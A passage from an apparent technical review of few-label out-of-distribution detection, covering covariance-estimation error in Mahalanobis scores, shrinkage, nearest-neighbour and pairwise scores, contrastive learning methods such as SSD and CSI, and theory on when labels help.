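With fewer than 240 features, the inverse exists but can be far from correct. The size of the error is known exactly if the features really are Gaussian with one shared covariance $\Sigma$. Take 128 features and 25 labels in each of 10 classes, and divide by $n-K=240$ instead of $n$ so that $\hat\Sigma$ is right on average. Its inverse is still too large on average:

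$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big]=\frac{n-K}{n-K-d-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{240}{111}\,\Sigma^{-1}\approx 2.16\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

Underestimating a variance raises its inverse more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the true variance is 1, estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 are right on average, but their inverses are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

With the true centre and covariance, the squared distance of an ID input from its own class would average 128, the number of features. With the estimates, a new ID input averages

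$$128\times\Big(1+\frac{1}{25}\Big)\times\frac{240}{111}\approx 288,$$

where the $1/25$ comes from the error in the centre. The labelled examples themselves average only $128\times 240/250\approx 123$, because the centres and covariance were fitted to them. The gap grows quickly with the number of features.

| Features | Average factor by which the inverse is too large | Mean squared distance, labelled examples | Mean squared distance, new ID inputs |
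|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.16 | 31 | 39 |
| 64 | 1.37 | 61 | 91 |
| 128 | 2.16 | 123 | 288 |
| 200 | 6.15 | 192 | 1,280 |
| 230 | 26.7 | 221 | 6,379 |

Setting the threshold on the labelled examples is therefore dangerous. With 128 features, a threshold that accepts 95% of these examples is at a squared distance of about 140. If the classes are well separated, nearly every new ID input lies beyond that threshold, so the detector rejects almost everything. With four labels in each of 100 classes, the average squared distance is 96 for labelled examples and 281 for new ID inputs.

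If the inverse were exactly 2.16 times too large in every direction, all distances would grow by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUROC would not change. But the error differs between directions, and this damages the ranking. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimates in this example range from about 0.07 to 3.0. The detector therefore multiplies squared deviations by about 14 in one direction and by a third in another, when it should weight them equally. Random variation among ID inputs in the overweighted directions can then hide a real difference in other directions.

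In the same example, suppose an outlier class has the same covariance as the known classes and a centre 5.7 standard deviations from the nearest known centre. The AUROC would be about 90% with the true centres and covariance, but about 80% with estimates from 250 labels. Using estimates means that the gap between the average distances of outliers and ID inputs, relative to the spread of those distances, is multiplied by roughly $\sqrt{1-d/(n-K)}$, which is 0.68 here.

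### Replacing only the covariance

The Gaussian example shows that a poor covariance estimate could spoil detection. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested whether it does in practice. They worked on chatbots, which classify a user's sentence by its intent, such as setting an alarm, and should recognise requests that match no known intent. They fine-tuned a pretrained RoBERTa model on five labelled sentences for each of 12 intents, 60 in all. They then kept the model fixed and changed only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance.

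With the 60 labelled sentences, AUROC was 85.0% and FPR95 was 75.4%. With about 30,000 training sentences, AUROC rose to 98.9% and FPR95 fell to 4.9%. A model fine-tuned on all the labels reached 99.8% AUROC, so the five-shot features were nearly as good as those trained on the full dataset. Most of the loss in performance with 60 sentences came from the covariance.

Talur and colleagues' results suggest that the lack of an inverse, to which they attribute the damage, is only part of the problem. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 sentences, but a covariance matrix for 768 features estimated from 400 sentences still has no inverse. A likely reason for the improvement is that the features vary mainly in far fewer than 768 directions, so 400 sentences are enough to measure the variation that matters.

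RoBERTa was pretrained on more than 160 gigabytes of text before the fine-tuning. A network trained only on the few labelled examples may have poor features as well as a poor covariance, and a better covariance would not improve the features.

### Shrinking the covariance

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

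Here $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance of the features and $I$ is the identity matrix, so the second term has the same variance in every direction. Shrinkage raises the smallest estimated variances and lowers the largest. It also makes the matrix invertible for any $\alpha$ above zero, unless the features don't vary at all. In the Gaussian example, $\alpha=0.1$ narrows the range of estimated variances from 0.07–3.0 to about 0.17–2.8 and lowers the largest weight from 14 to 6.

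A larger $\alpha$ removes more noise but also more of the real differences between directions. At $\alpha=1$ the score ranks inputs by Euclidean distance to the nearest centre. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses the data to estimate the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix.

Talur and colleagues compared shrinkage with the plain covariance on four intent datasets, with five and ten labels per intent. They also tried a diagonal matrix, which keeps each feature's variance and sets all covariances to zero. The table gives the AUROC with five labels per intent and $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1.

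| Dataset | Known intents | Labels in total | Plain | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse intents | 3 | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| ROSTD | 12 | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

Shrinkage gained 23.5 points with 15 labels and only half a point with 750. All classes share one covariance matrix, so the accuracy of the estimated matrix depends on the total number of labels, not on the number per class. With ten labels per intent, CLINC150 has 1,500 labels for 768 features, and the plain and shrunken versions scored the same. Choosing $\alpha$ by the Ledoit–Wolf method always scored within about 0.1 points of using the fixed value.

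With shrinkage, the Mahalanobis score did about as well as the energy score. It was ahead by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three datasets and slightly behind on CLINC150. On ROSTD it remained 4.5 points below the AUROC reached with 30,000 sentences, so shrinkage recovered about two thirds of the AUROC lost to the poor covariance estimate.

Shrinkage has since become common in Mahalanobis detectors. *SABRE* (2026) compares several detectors on features from a fixed pretrained network, and uses the same Ledoit–Wolf-style estimate for every detector that needs a Mahalanobis distance, including the plain Mahalanobis baseline. This makes the comparison fairer, because a new method could otherwise look better only because it had a more stable covariance estimate.

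A more accurate covariance estimate cannot fix every weakness of the distance score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines outliers that differ from in-distribution (ID) inputs mainly in directions where ID inputs already vary a lot. Even a perfect estimate would leave this problem, because the inverse covariance gives those directions little weight.

### Estimating fewer numbers

A full covariance matrix for 128 features contains 8,256 distinct numbers, and a diagonal one contains 128. In the Gaussian example, each estimated variance is typically off by about 9%, however many features there are. But with a diagonal matrix, the detector misses unusual combinations of features whose individual values are normal. This made little difference on the intent datasets, where the diagonal matrix scored at most about half a point below shrinkage.

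A diagonal matrix also makes it more feasible to give each class its own covariance. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that covariances differ between ImageNet classes by more than chance would explain. They therefore estimated a matrix for each class and pulled it towards the shared one by an amount chosen from the data. In simulations with two features, this clearly beat estimating each class's matrix separately when classes had few examples, and the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

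The approach did not carry over to full matrices with many features. On ImageNet, with 768 features, separate full matrices gave an AUROC of 70.7% on near outliers, compared with 79.3% for a shared matrix, even though each class had roughly a thousand images and its matrix was pulled towards the shared one. Separate diagonal matrices did slightly better than the shared matrix on near outliers (80.6%) but worse on far ones (90.9% against 92.7%). With 25 labels per class, a full matrix estimated from one class alone has a rank of at most 24, so nearly all of it would have to come from the shared estimate.

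Another option is to keep only the few directions in which the features vary most and estimate a full covariance from those. With 32 directions instead of 128, the inverse in the Gaussian example is only 1.16 times too large. But this makes it impossible to detect outliers that differ from the known classes only in the discarded directions.

The relative Mahalanobis score, a variant, reduces the number of directions in a different way. It computes the squared distance to the overall centre of the data, using the covariance of all the data around that centre, and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest class centre. If both covariances come from the same examples with the same divisor, they differ only by the spread of the class centres. Most directions then cancel, and the score depends on at most $K-1$ combinations of the features, or nine for ten classes. In the benchmark that Linderman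 and colleagues used, the relative score raised the AUROC on near outliers from 58.9% to 80.2% on CIFAR-100, with networks that had all the training labels. With few labels, the gain could be smaller because the combinations depend on the noisy inverse covariance.

### Taking the covariance from the unlabelled pool

The unlabelled pool may contain thousands of ID examples, which could supply the missing information about the covariance. Talur and colleagues' formula, as written, subtracts the overall mean from every example instead of the mean of its class. This requires no labels, so their 30,000 sentences could have come from an unlabelled pool with no OOD examples.

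Estimating the variation within classes requires knowing which class centre to subtract from each example. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses predicted classes for this. Its method runs an object detector on ID training images, groups the detected objects by predicted class, and computes the centres and shared covariance from these groups. It then applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to the covariance. Wrong predictions add some of the distance between classes to the estimated variation within them, so the method works best with an accurate classifier.

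A mixed pool creates a worse problem, because outliers in it increase the estimated variance in exactly the directions that would reveal them. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the pool consists of outliers in one compact group, and everything else belongs to one known class with the same covariance. Let $\Delta$ be the true squared distance between their centres. Measured with the covariance of the whole pool, it becomes

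$$\frac{\Delta}{1+\pi(1-\pi)\Delta}\;<\;\frac{1}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

In the CIFAR-10 pool of Zhou and colleagues, about one image in six is an outlier, so the squared distance between the ID and outlier centres cannot exceed 7.2, however different the outliers are. With 128 features, the squared distances of ID inputs average about 128 and typically vary by 16, so the outliers would be almost impossible to notice. If the same number of outliers formed 20 equal groups in separate directions, the limit for each group would be about 121, and they would be much easier to detect. Contamination is therefore most harmful when the outliers resemble each other, as when a clinic's unlabelled images include many cases of one unfamiliar disease.

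*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes a similar distortion within the ID training data. A few atypical examples that lie towards the outliers can stretch the covariance in that direction and reduce the outliers' Mahalanobis distance.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* gives an extreme case. Its detector fits one Gaussian, with shrinkage, to 77 measurements of how a transformer responds to perturbations. When memos, the class treated as the outlier, were also in the training data, the AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance. It rose to 91.1% after memos were removed. Removing them also changed the network, so the covariance may not explain the whole difference. Still, a detector fitted to contaminated data is likely to accept the contaminants as normal.

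### Distances that need no covariance

A detector can avoid the covariance altogether by measuring ordinary distances to individual examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first divide each feature vector by its length, giving $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. They then find the $k$-th nearest training example, $z_{(k)}$, and use the negative distance to it as the score:

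$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

This method needs no inverse and does not require the classes to be Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary classifier, its average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score on the same network.

The score can also work with few reference examples. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images for the search, or about ten per class, and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10. With their best network, FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. But that network had learned its features from the labels of all the training images. Ten examples per class can therefore be enough to measure distances in good features, but the experiment did not test whether ten labels per class are enough to learn such features.

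The nearest-neighbour score's advantage over the Mahalanobis score may come partly from dividing each feature vector by its length. Without this step, its FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points higher. Müller and Hein tested both scores on a network trained with the same kind of contrastive loss as Sun and colleagues' best one. The FPR95 was 47.0% for the nearest-neighbour score and 95.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. Dividing by length lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 to 44.5%. Across Müller and Hein's 44 models, even the plain Mahalanobis score was better on average than the nearest-neighbour score. But all these networks had abundant labels, so the covariance was much easier to estimate than it would be from 250 labels.

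Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, designed a score without a covariance specifically for small datasets. They call it pairwise OOD detection, or POD. It averages the squared distances from an input to $M=20$ labelled examples of each class, $z_{c1},\dots,z_{cM}$, and takes the smallest average:

$$S_{\text{POD}}(x)=-\min_c\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(z_{cj})\rVert^2.$$

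Although it compares pairs of examples, the average for each class depends on the input only through its distance to the class centre. If $\bar\phi_c$ is the mean of the $M$ examples, then

$$\frac1M\sum_{j}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(z_{cj})\rVert^2=\lVert\phi(x)-\bar\phi_c\rVert^2+\frac1M\sum_{j}\lVert\phi(z_{cj})-\bar\phi_c\rVert^2.$$

The last term is a constant that measures how spread out the class is, so POD is the ordinary squared distance to a class centre plus a penalty for spread-out classes. ID inputs from a spread-out class already tend to lie farther from its centre, and the penalty makes the detector even more likely to reject them.

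### Tajwar and colleagues: 10% of the labels

Tajwar and colleagues compared the softmax score, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and POD on 16 pairs of an ID dataset and an outlier dataset. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For each, they trained one ResNet-34 on all the labelled images and another on 10% of them (5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and about 7,300 for SVHN). They used no unlabelled images. Training on 10% of the images instead of all of them reduced accuracy from 96% to 82% on CIFAR-10, from 79% to 37% on CIFAR-100 and from 96% to 92% on SVHN.

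The Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with all the data, but on only three with 10% of the data. In this small-data setting, POD beat the Mahalanobis score on 10 pairs but beat ODIN on only three.

Counting wins makes the reversal look larger than it was. Six of the Mahalanobis score's 13 losses to ODIN were with SVHN as the in-distribution data, by about one point each. Two of its three wins were with SVHN as the outliers, by 34 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all 16 pairs, the two scores have nearly the same AUROC.

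| Score | All labels | 10% of labels | 10% of labels, tuned on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.4 | 77.2 | – |
| ODIN | 88.5 | 77.8 | 84.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.9 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| POD | 89.6 | 78.4 | – |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis score's decline to the difficulty of estimating the covariance, but they did not test this explanation. POD uses no covariance, yet it lost 11.2 points on average, compared with 12.3 for the Mahalanobis score. This suggests that covariance estimation accounts for only a small part of the average decline. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where POD lost 19 points and the Mahalanobis score lost 23.

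The Gaussian calculation is consistent with this. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, and with 5,000 labels the estimated inverse covariance is only about 1.11 times too large. The relative gap between outliers and ID inputs shrinks by about 5%, compared with 32% in the example with 250 labels.

Worse features are a more likely cause, since they would affect POD as well. The covariance may also have been wrong because it and the centres were estimated from the same images the network had trained on for 1,000 passes, which the Gaussian calculation doesn't account for. Training pulls those images towards their class centres more than it pulls new ones, so the estimated variances may have been too small even with enough examples. Estimating the covariance from ID images held out of training would show how much this matters.

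### Zhou and colleagues: 250 and 400 labels

Zhou and colleagues used far fewer labels, and the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on all eight of their pairs, by 7 to 28 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 and by 9 to 47 points on CIFAR-100. But ODIN was a weak baseline. On CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the Mahalanobis score still accepted 90% of the Tiny ImageNet patches, slightly more than ODIN did.

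Both groups used the shrunken versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN as outliers, so their Mahalanobis AUROCs, shown in the table, are directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues report the untuned score only for CIFAR-10.

| Known classes | Outliers | 5,000 labels, untuned | 5,000 labels, tuned | 250 or 400 labels, untuned | 250 or 400 labels, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.9 | 87.9 | 91.0 | 86.9 |
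| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 82.0 | 90.0 | 93.5 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 52.0 | 59.4 | – | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 50.9 | 58.0 | – | 78.5 |

The number of labels cannot explain why the Mahalanobis score did well here. On CIFAR-10 it did at least about as well with 250 labels as with 5,000, and it did much better with 400 labels on CIFAR-100 than with 5,000. But the number of labels probably helps explain why ODIN did badly. With 5,000 labels, Tajwar and colleagues had a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right 82% of the time, and untuned ODIN reached 77.6% and 84.8% on these two outlier sets. With 250 labels it reached only 59.1% and 69.1%.

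Tuning on outliers is not a good explanation either. In the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues used outliers to choose how much weight the Mahalanobis score gave each layer of the network, but did not use them to tune ODIN. However, the untuned Mahalanobis score, which they tested separately, did better than the tuned one on both CIFAR-10 pairs. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned both methods, ODIN gained more. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the tuned Mahalanobis score also became much worse when the test outliers came from a different dataset than the tuning outliers.

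That leaves the features as the most likely explanation. Tajwar and colleagues' network learned only from 5,000 labelled images, while Zhou and colleagues' network learned without labels from the whole pool, including the test outliers. The Mahalanobis score could use the second network's features directly, without the poorly trained classifier that ODIN depends on. The two studies also used different network architectures and layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features.

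Zhou and colleagues nevertheless attribute the Mahalanobis score's remaining errors to the inaccurate covariance, so they replace the score with distances in a learned space. Their explanation is plausible with so few labels, but they did not try shrinkage or compute the covariance from all the ID images while keeping the features fixed. It is therefore unclear how much of the later improvement a better covariance alone could have achieved.

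## Learning features without labels, and what labels add

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, features learned this way could separate outliers from in-distribution (ID) images reasonably well. The method can make up for scarce labels if the features keep the differences between known and unknown classes, but its training doesn't refer to classes.

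### Telling images apart

SimCLR, the form of contrastive learning that Zhou and colleagues used, comes from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. An encoder turns each copy $x_i$ into features $\phi(x_i)$. A small second network $h$, the projection head, maps the features to another vector, which SimCLR divides by its length:

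$$u_i=\frac{h(\phi(x_i))}{\lVert h(\phi(x_i))\rVert}.$$

If copy $j$ comes from the same image as copy $i$, the loss for copy $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{u_i^\top u_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{u_i^\top u_k/\tau}},$$

and training minimises the average over all $2N$ copies. The product $u_i^\top u_k$ is the cosine similarity of two copies, which lies between −1 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The fraction is a softmax, so the network is solving a classification problem: it has to pick out the partner from $2N-1$ candidates. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) develops this connection and derives a loss of similar form from supervised learning.

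In a batch of two dogs and a truck, one copy of the first dog might have a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, 0.6 to both copies of the second dog and 0 to both copies of the truck. At $\tau=0.5$ the softmax gives the partner 41%, each copy of the second dog 23% and each copy of the truck 7%. The loss pushes the wrong candidates away in proportion to these percentages, so it pushes the second dog away more than three times as hard as the truck.

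At $\tau=0.01$ the partner already gets almost 100% of the probability, so the network has almost nothing more to learn from this copy. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) reports the effect on a detector built on SimCLR features. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC fell from 89.5% at a temperature of 0.5 to 71.6% at 0.01.

### Why classes form clusters anyway

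SimCLR's loss pushes apart the features of different images, even when both show dogs, yet the features it produces still group dogs together. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 without labels and then fitted a linear classifier to the features. The classifier was correct for 90.5% of images.

The usual explanation is that altered copies of different images can be nearly identical. A tight crop of brown fur could come from either of two dogs, and the encoder has to give near-identical crops near-identical features. Training pulls the features of each dog's other copies towards those of the crop, so the two dogs end up close together. Dogs and trucks share few crops, so training does not draw them together in this way.

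This works the same way for known and unknown classes. Foxes in an unlabelled pool can form their own cluster if their crops overlap more with each other than with crops of dogs. If the pool contains no foxes, the encoder can represent a fox only with features it learned from other images, so foxes are less certain to form a separate cluster.

The encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between two altered copies of an image, so the choice of alterations determines what the features leave out. Tack and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, treating each class in turn as known and the other nine as outliers. With SimCLR's usual alterations, the average AUROC was 87.9%. It fell to 78.8% without colour distortion and to 55.7% without cropping. Adding random rotation to the usual alterations also lowered it, to 76.5%, so more alterations are not always better. The right choice depends on the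 data. For skin photographs, colour distortion could teach an encoder to ignore the redness that distinguishes one condition from another.

### SSD: one Gaussian around everything

Sehwag and colleagues turned SimCLR into a detector that uses no class labels. Their method, SSD, trains the encoder on unlabelled ID images, divides each feature vector by its length to get $z$, and groups the training features into clusters with k-means. The score is the negative Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, using each cluster's own centre and covariance:

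$$S_{\text{SSD}}(x)=-\min_m\,(z-\mu_m)^\top\Sigma_m^{-1}(z-\mu_m).$$

A single cluster worked best with features from the last part of the network, so the final detector fits one Gaussian to all the in-distribution data without using class structure.

The Mahalanobis weighting matters a lot here. Sehwag and colleagues measured how well each direction of variation, on its own, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and found that the directions in which in-distribution features varied most were the least useful. Keeping only those directions, which is one way to cope with a shortage of labels, would have discarded most of the useful information.

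The table compares SSD's AUROC with that of a network trained on all the labels.

| Known classes | Outliers | SSD, no labels | All labels, Mahalanobis | All labels, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.6 | 99.6 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 94.9 | 94.5 | 78.9 |

Sehwag and colleagues emphasise the comparison using the Mahalanobis score, in which label-free features often did better. The third row shows that this comparison is too generous to label-free features. Labels appear to lower performance by 14 points with the Mahalanobis score, but the same labelled network beat SSD by eight points with the softmax score. The labelled features evidently held information about near outliers that the Mahalanobis score missed.

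The contrastive loss can also use labels directly, by treating all images of a class as partners. This raised AUROC from 90.6% to 93.4% on the first pair. On the third pair, AUROC reached 78.3%, but only after the researchers added a small classifier and went back to the softmax score.

SSD needs no labels, but it does need many images known to be ID. Each CIFAR dataset supplied 50,000. Sehwag and colleagues also tested SSD on STL-10, a collection of higher-resolution photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC was 94.7% when they trained on the 5,000 labelled images without using the labels, and 99.4% when they added 10,000 unlabelled images. A network trained on the same 5,000 images with their labels reached only 84.0% with the Mahalanobis score. These outliers were easier to detect than they sound, though, because the researchers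 had to enlarge CIFAR-100's images from 32 to 96 pixels across, and a detector could have recognised many of them by their blur.

### CSI: rotated images as stand-ins for outliers

Tack and colleagues found a better use for the rotations that harmed SimCLR. Their method, CSI, rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the four versions as different images. Copies count as partners only if they come from the same image at the same rotation. The network also learns to predict the rotation. This trains it to separate ordinary images from altered ones that look slightly wrong, without any real outliers.

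CSI's basic score uses the output of the projection head before division by length, $v(x)=h(\phi(x))$. It multiplies the cosine similarity to the most similar training image $x_m$ by the length of the vector:

$$S_{\text{con}}(x)=\max_m\,\cos\big(v(x),v(x_m)\big)\cdot\lVert v(x)\rVert.$$

The length helps because contrastive training tends to give in-distribution images longer vectors. The full score sums this quantity over the four rotations and adds the rotation classifier's output for the correct rotation. In the tests with one known CIFAR-10 class, the complete method reached an AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 87.9% for SimCLR.

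Rotation is useful only if a rotated image looks unusual. For photographs of textures, which look much the same when rotated, it made detection worse than with plain SimCLR, and adding noise worked better. Tissue slides and close-up skin photographs often have no natural upright position, so rotation may be a poor choice for them too.

Tack and colleagues also found that the shrunken versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN released by Liang and colleagues contain artefacts from incorrect resizing, which make the images easy to recognise even from simple image statistics. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.6% to 93.3% on a corrected version of Tiny ImageNet and from 97.5% to 90.3% on a corrected version of LSUN. Zhou and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues both tested on shrunken versions of these datasets. If they used the released files, their results partly measure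 detection of artefacts. The concern is greater for Zhou and colleagues because their encoder trained on the outlier images and could have learned the artefacts.

### When the pool also holds outliers

SSD and CSI both assume that every training image is ID. A training pool that mixes ID and OOD images violates this assumption both when the encoder learns its features and when the detector computes its score.

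Training an encoder on outliers could make its features better or worse for detection. The encoder can learn what sets the outliers apart, which probably helped in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Sehwag and colleagues' result on STL-10 also suggests a benefit, because that dataset's unlabelled part includes animals and vehicles from outside the ten classes. However, Tack and colleagues found that adding outliers from another source to CSI's training made detection worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss, which also trains the network to tell the outliers apart from each other, and this doesn't help detection. They added known outliers to a clean dataset, so their finding may not apply to a pool in which nobody knows which images are outliers.

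The effect on the score is easier to predict. CSI's score uses the cosine similarity between an image and its nearest training image, which is 1 for an outlier that is itself in the training pool. A new outlier of the same kind will also have close matches there. SSD has a similar problem because outliers shift the centre and stretch the covariance. Good features cannot prevent this, because even if the foxes form a perfectly separate cluster, the detector has no information that identifies the cluster as unknown.

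A few labels can supply that information. If the detector searches only the labelled images for matches, it no longer treats outliers in the pool as examples of ID data. But with 250 labels on CIFAR-10, it has only 25 images to cover the variation within each class, such as all the different kinds of dog.

### Du and colleagues: when labels help

Labels can do more than mark which clusters are known, because training on them also changes the features. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, analysed this effect mathematically. They represent the ID data as a graph in which every possible altered copy is a point. Let $p(x\mid\bar x)$ be the probability that altering the original image $\bar x$ produces the copy $x$. Without labels, the strength of the link between two copies is the probability of obtaining both from one original:

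$$\zeta^{(u)}_{xx'}=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[p(x\mid\bar x)\,p(x'\mid\bar x)\big].$$

Labels add a second term, which links copies of any two images from the same class:

$$\zeta^{(l)}_{xx'}=w_u\,\zeta^{(u)}_{xx'}+w_l\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{\bar x\sim c}\big[p(x\mid\bar x)\big]\;\mathbb{E}_{\bar x'\sim c}\big[p(x'\mid\bar x')\big].$$

The weights $w_u$ and $w_l$ set how much each term counts.

Suppose the data consist of two dog photographs, and a crop of either one shows that dog's head half the time and otherwise a patch of brown fur that looks the same in both. Without labels, each head has a link of strength 1/8 to the fur, and the heads are connected to each other only through it. Labelling both photographs "dog" adds a direct link between the heads of strength $w_l\times\frac14\times\frac14=\frac{w_l}{16}$. If the photographs had no crops in common, the label would be the only connection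 between the dogs.

The next step turns the graph into features. Du and colleagues put all the link strengths into a matrix and scale it so that points with many links do not dominate. They then look for $k$ features per point whose products reproduce the scaled matrix $\tilde A$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_F\,\lVert\tilde A-FF^\top\rVert_F^2.$$

The solution consists of the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $\tilde A$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, and it gives strongly linked points similar features. A neural network can learn the same features, up to scaling, with a contrastive loss. Without labels, and with $w_u=1$, that loss is

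$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)^\top g(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(x)^\top g(x^-)\big)^2\big],$$

where $g$ is the network, $x^+$ is another copy of the same image and $x^-$ is a copy of a random image. It differs from SimCLR's loss but also pulls partners together and pushes other copies apart.

Outliers are absent from training, so their features come from their links to the ID points. These features, $F_{\text{ood}}$, minimise $\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}-F_{\text{ood}}F^\top\rVert_F^2$, where $\tilde A_{\text{OI}}$ holds the links. An outlier that resembles many ID images therefore gets features close to theirs.

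Du and colleagues judge the features by how well a linear classifier, called a probe, can separate ID inputs from outliers. They derive an upper limit on the probe's error, once for features learned without labels and once for features learned with them. The error gap $\mathcal{G}$ is the first limit minus the second. If the leading eigenvalues of $\tilde A$ are well separated from the rest, then

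$$\mathcal{G}\;\ge\;\frac{C\,w_l}{N+M}\Big[1+\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F^2\big(2N^2-\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F^2\big)\Big]\lVert q\rVert_F^2,$$

where $N$ is now the number of ID points, $M$ is the number of outliers, $C$ is a positive constant and $q$ records how strongly each ID point is linked to each class.

The difference in round brackets is always positive, so the guaranteed gain from labels grows with $\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F^2$, the total strength of the links between outliers and ID data. Labels should therefore help most with near outliers. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that knows two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. Without labels, a third breed, the Scottish Fold, can get the same features as the known two, while dogs get different features with or without labels. In a small simulation with three known classes, labels cut the probe's error from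 9% to zero for near outliers. For far outliers, the error was zero even without labels.

The result is a guarantee about the gap between two upper limits on error, so the actual errors could behave differently. The probe also trains on example outliers, which most detectors don't have.

### The CIFAR-100 tests

Du and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-100 with and without its labels, using the two versions of their contrastive loss. In one set of tests, they trained the probe on 75% of the images in an outlier dataset and tested it on the rest. In the other, they trained it on 300,000 random images and tested it on outliers from different datasets. The table gives AUROC for the first set and FPR95 for the second.

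| Outliers | AUROC, same type: no labels | AUROC, same type: labels | FPR95, other type: no labels | FPR95, other type: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 85.93 | 89.01 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| House numbers | 99.96 | 99.97 | 75.6 | 68.7 |
| Textures | 99.80 | 99.86 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Places | 99.98 | 99.99 | 75.4 | 66.6 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 99.95 | 99.91 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
| LSUN, patches | 99.20 | 99.35 | 63.4 | 51.4 |

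When the probe was tested on familiar types of outlier, labels added 3.1 points of AUROC on near outliers and almost nothing on far ones. This fits the theory, but the far results had no room to improve. The tests with unfamiliar outliers are more informative because no result was close to perfect. In those tests, labels raised AUROC by 12.3 points on CIFAR-10, to 67.7%, and by 6.1 points on far outliers.

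In the same tests, labels lowered FPR95 more for far outliers than for near ones, by an average of 7.4 points on the five far datasets and 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. At the threshold an engineer would probably use, the detector still accepted 91% of the near outliers. The claim that labels matter most for near outliers therefore holds for AUROC but not for FPR95.

Tack and colleagues trained CSI on 30 ImageNet classes with and without labels, and their results fit the theory only partly. Labels raised AUROC from 85.2% to 97.4% on photographs of pets, but the largest gain, from 78.3% to 94.0%, was on photographs of places, which do not obviously resemble the known classes. Labels made no real difference on food. The labelled version used the softmax score and the unlabelled version used CSI's own score, so the features may not account for the whole difference.

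Du and colleagues compare full labelling with none. In their theory, $w_l$ sets how much the labels count, but no term represents the number of labels. With four labels per class, the second term would directly link only copies of those four images, and all other images would still be linked only through shared crops. It is therefore an open question how many labels are needed to get most of the benefit. The effect of a mixed pool is also an open question, because the graph contains only ID data.

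Detection depends on how detailed the labels are as well as how many there are. When Sehwag and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two or five groups, detectors trained on these coarser labels were much worse at recognising CIFAR-100 images as out-of-distribution.

### Differences that label-free training ignores

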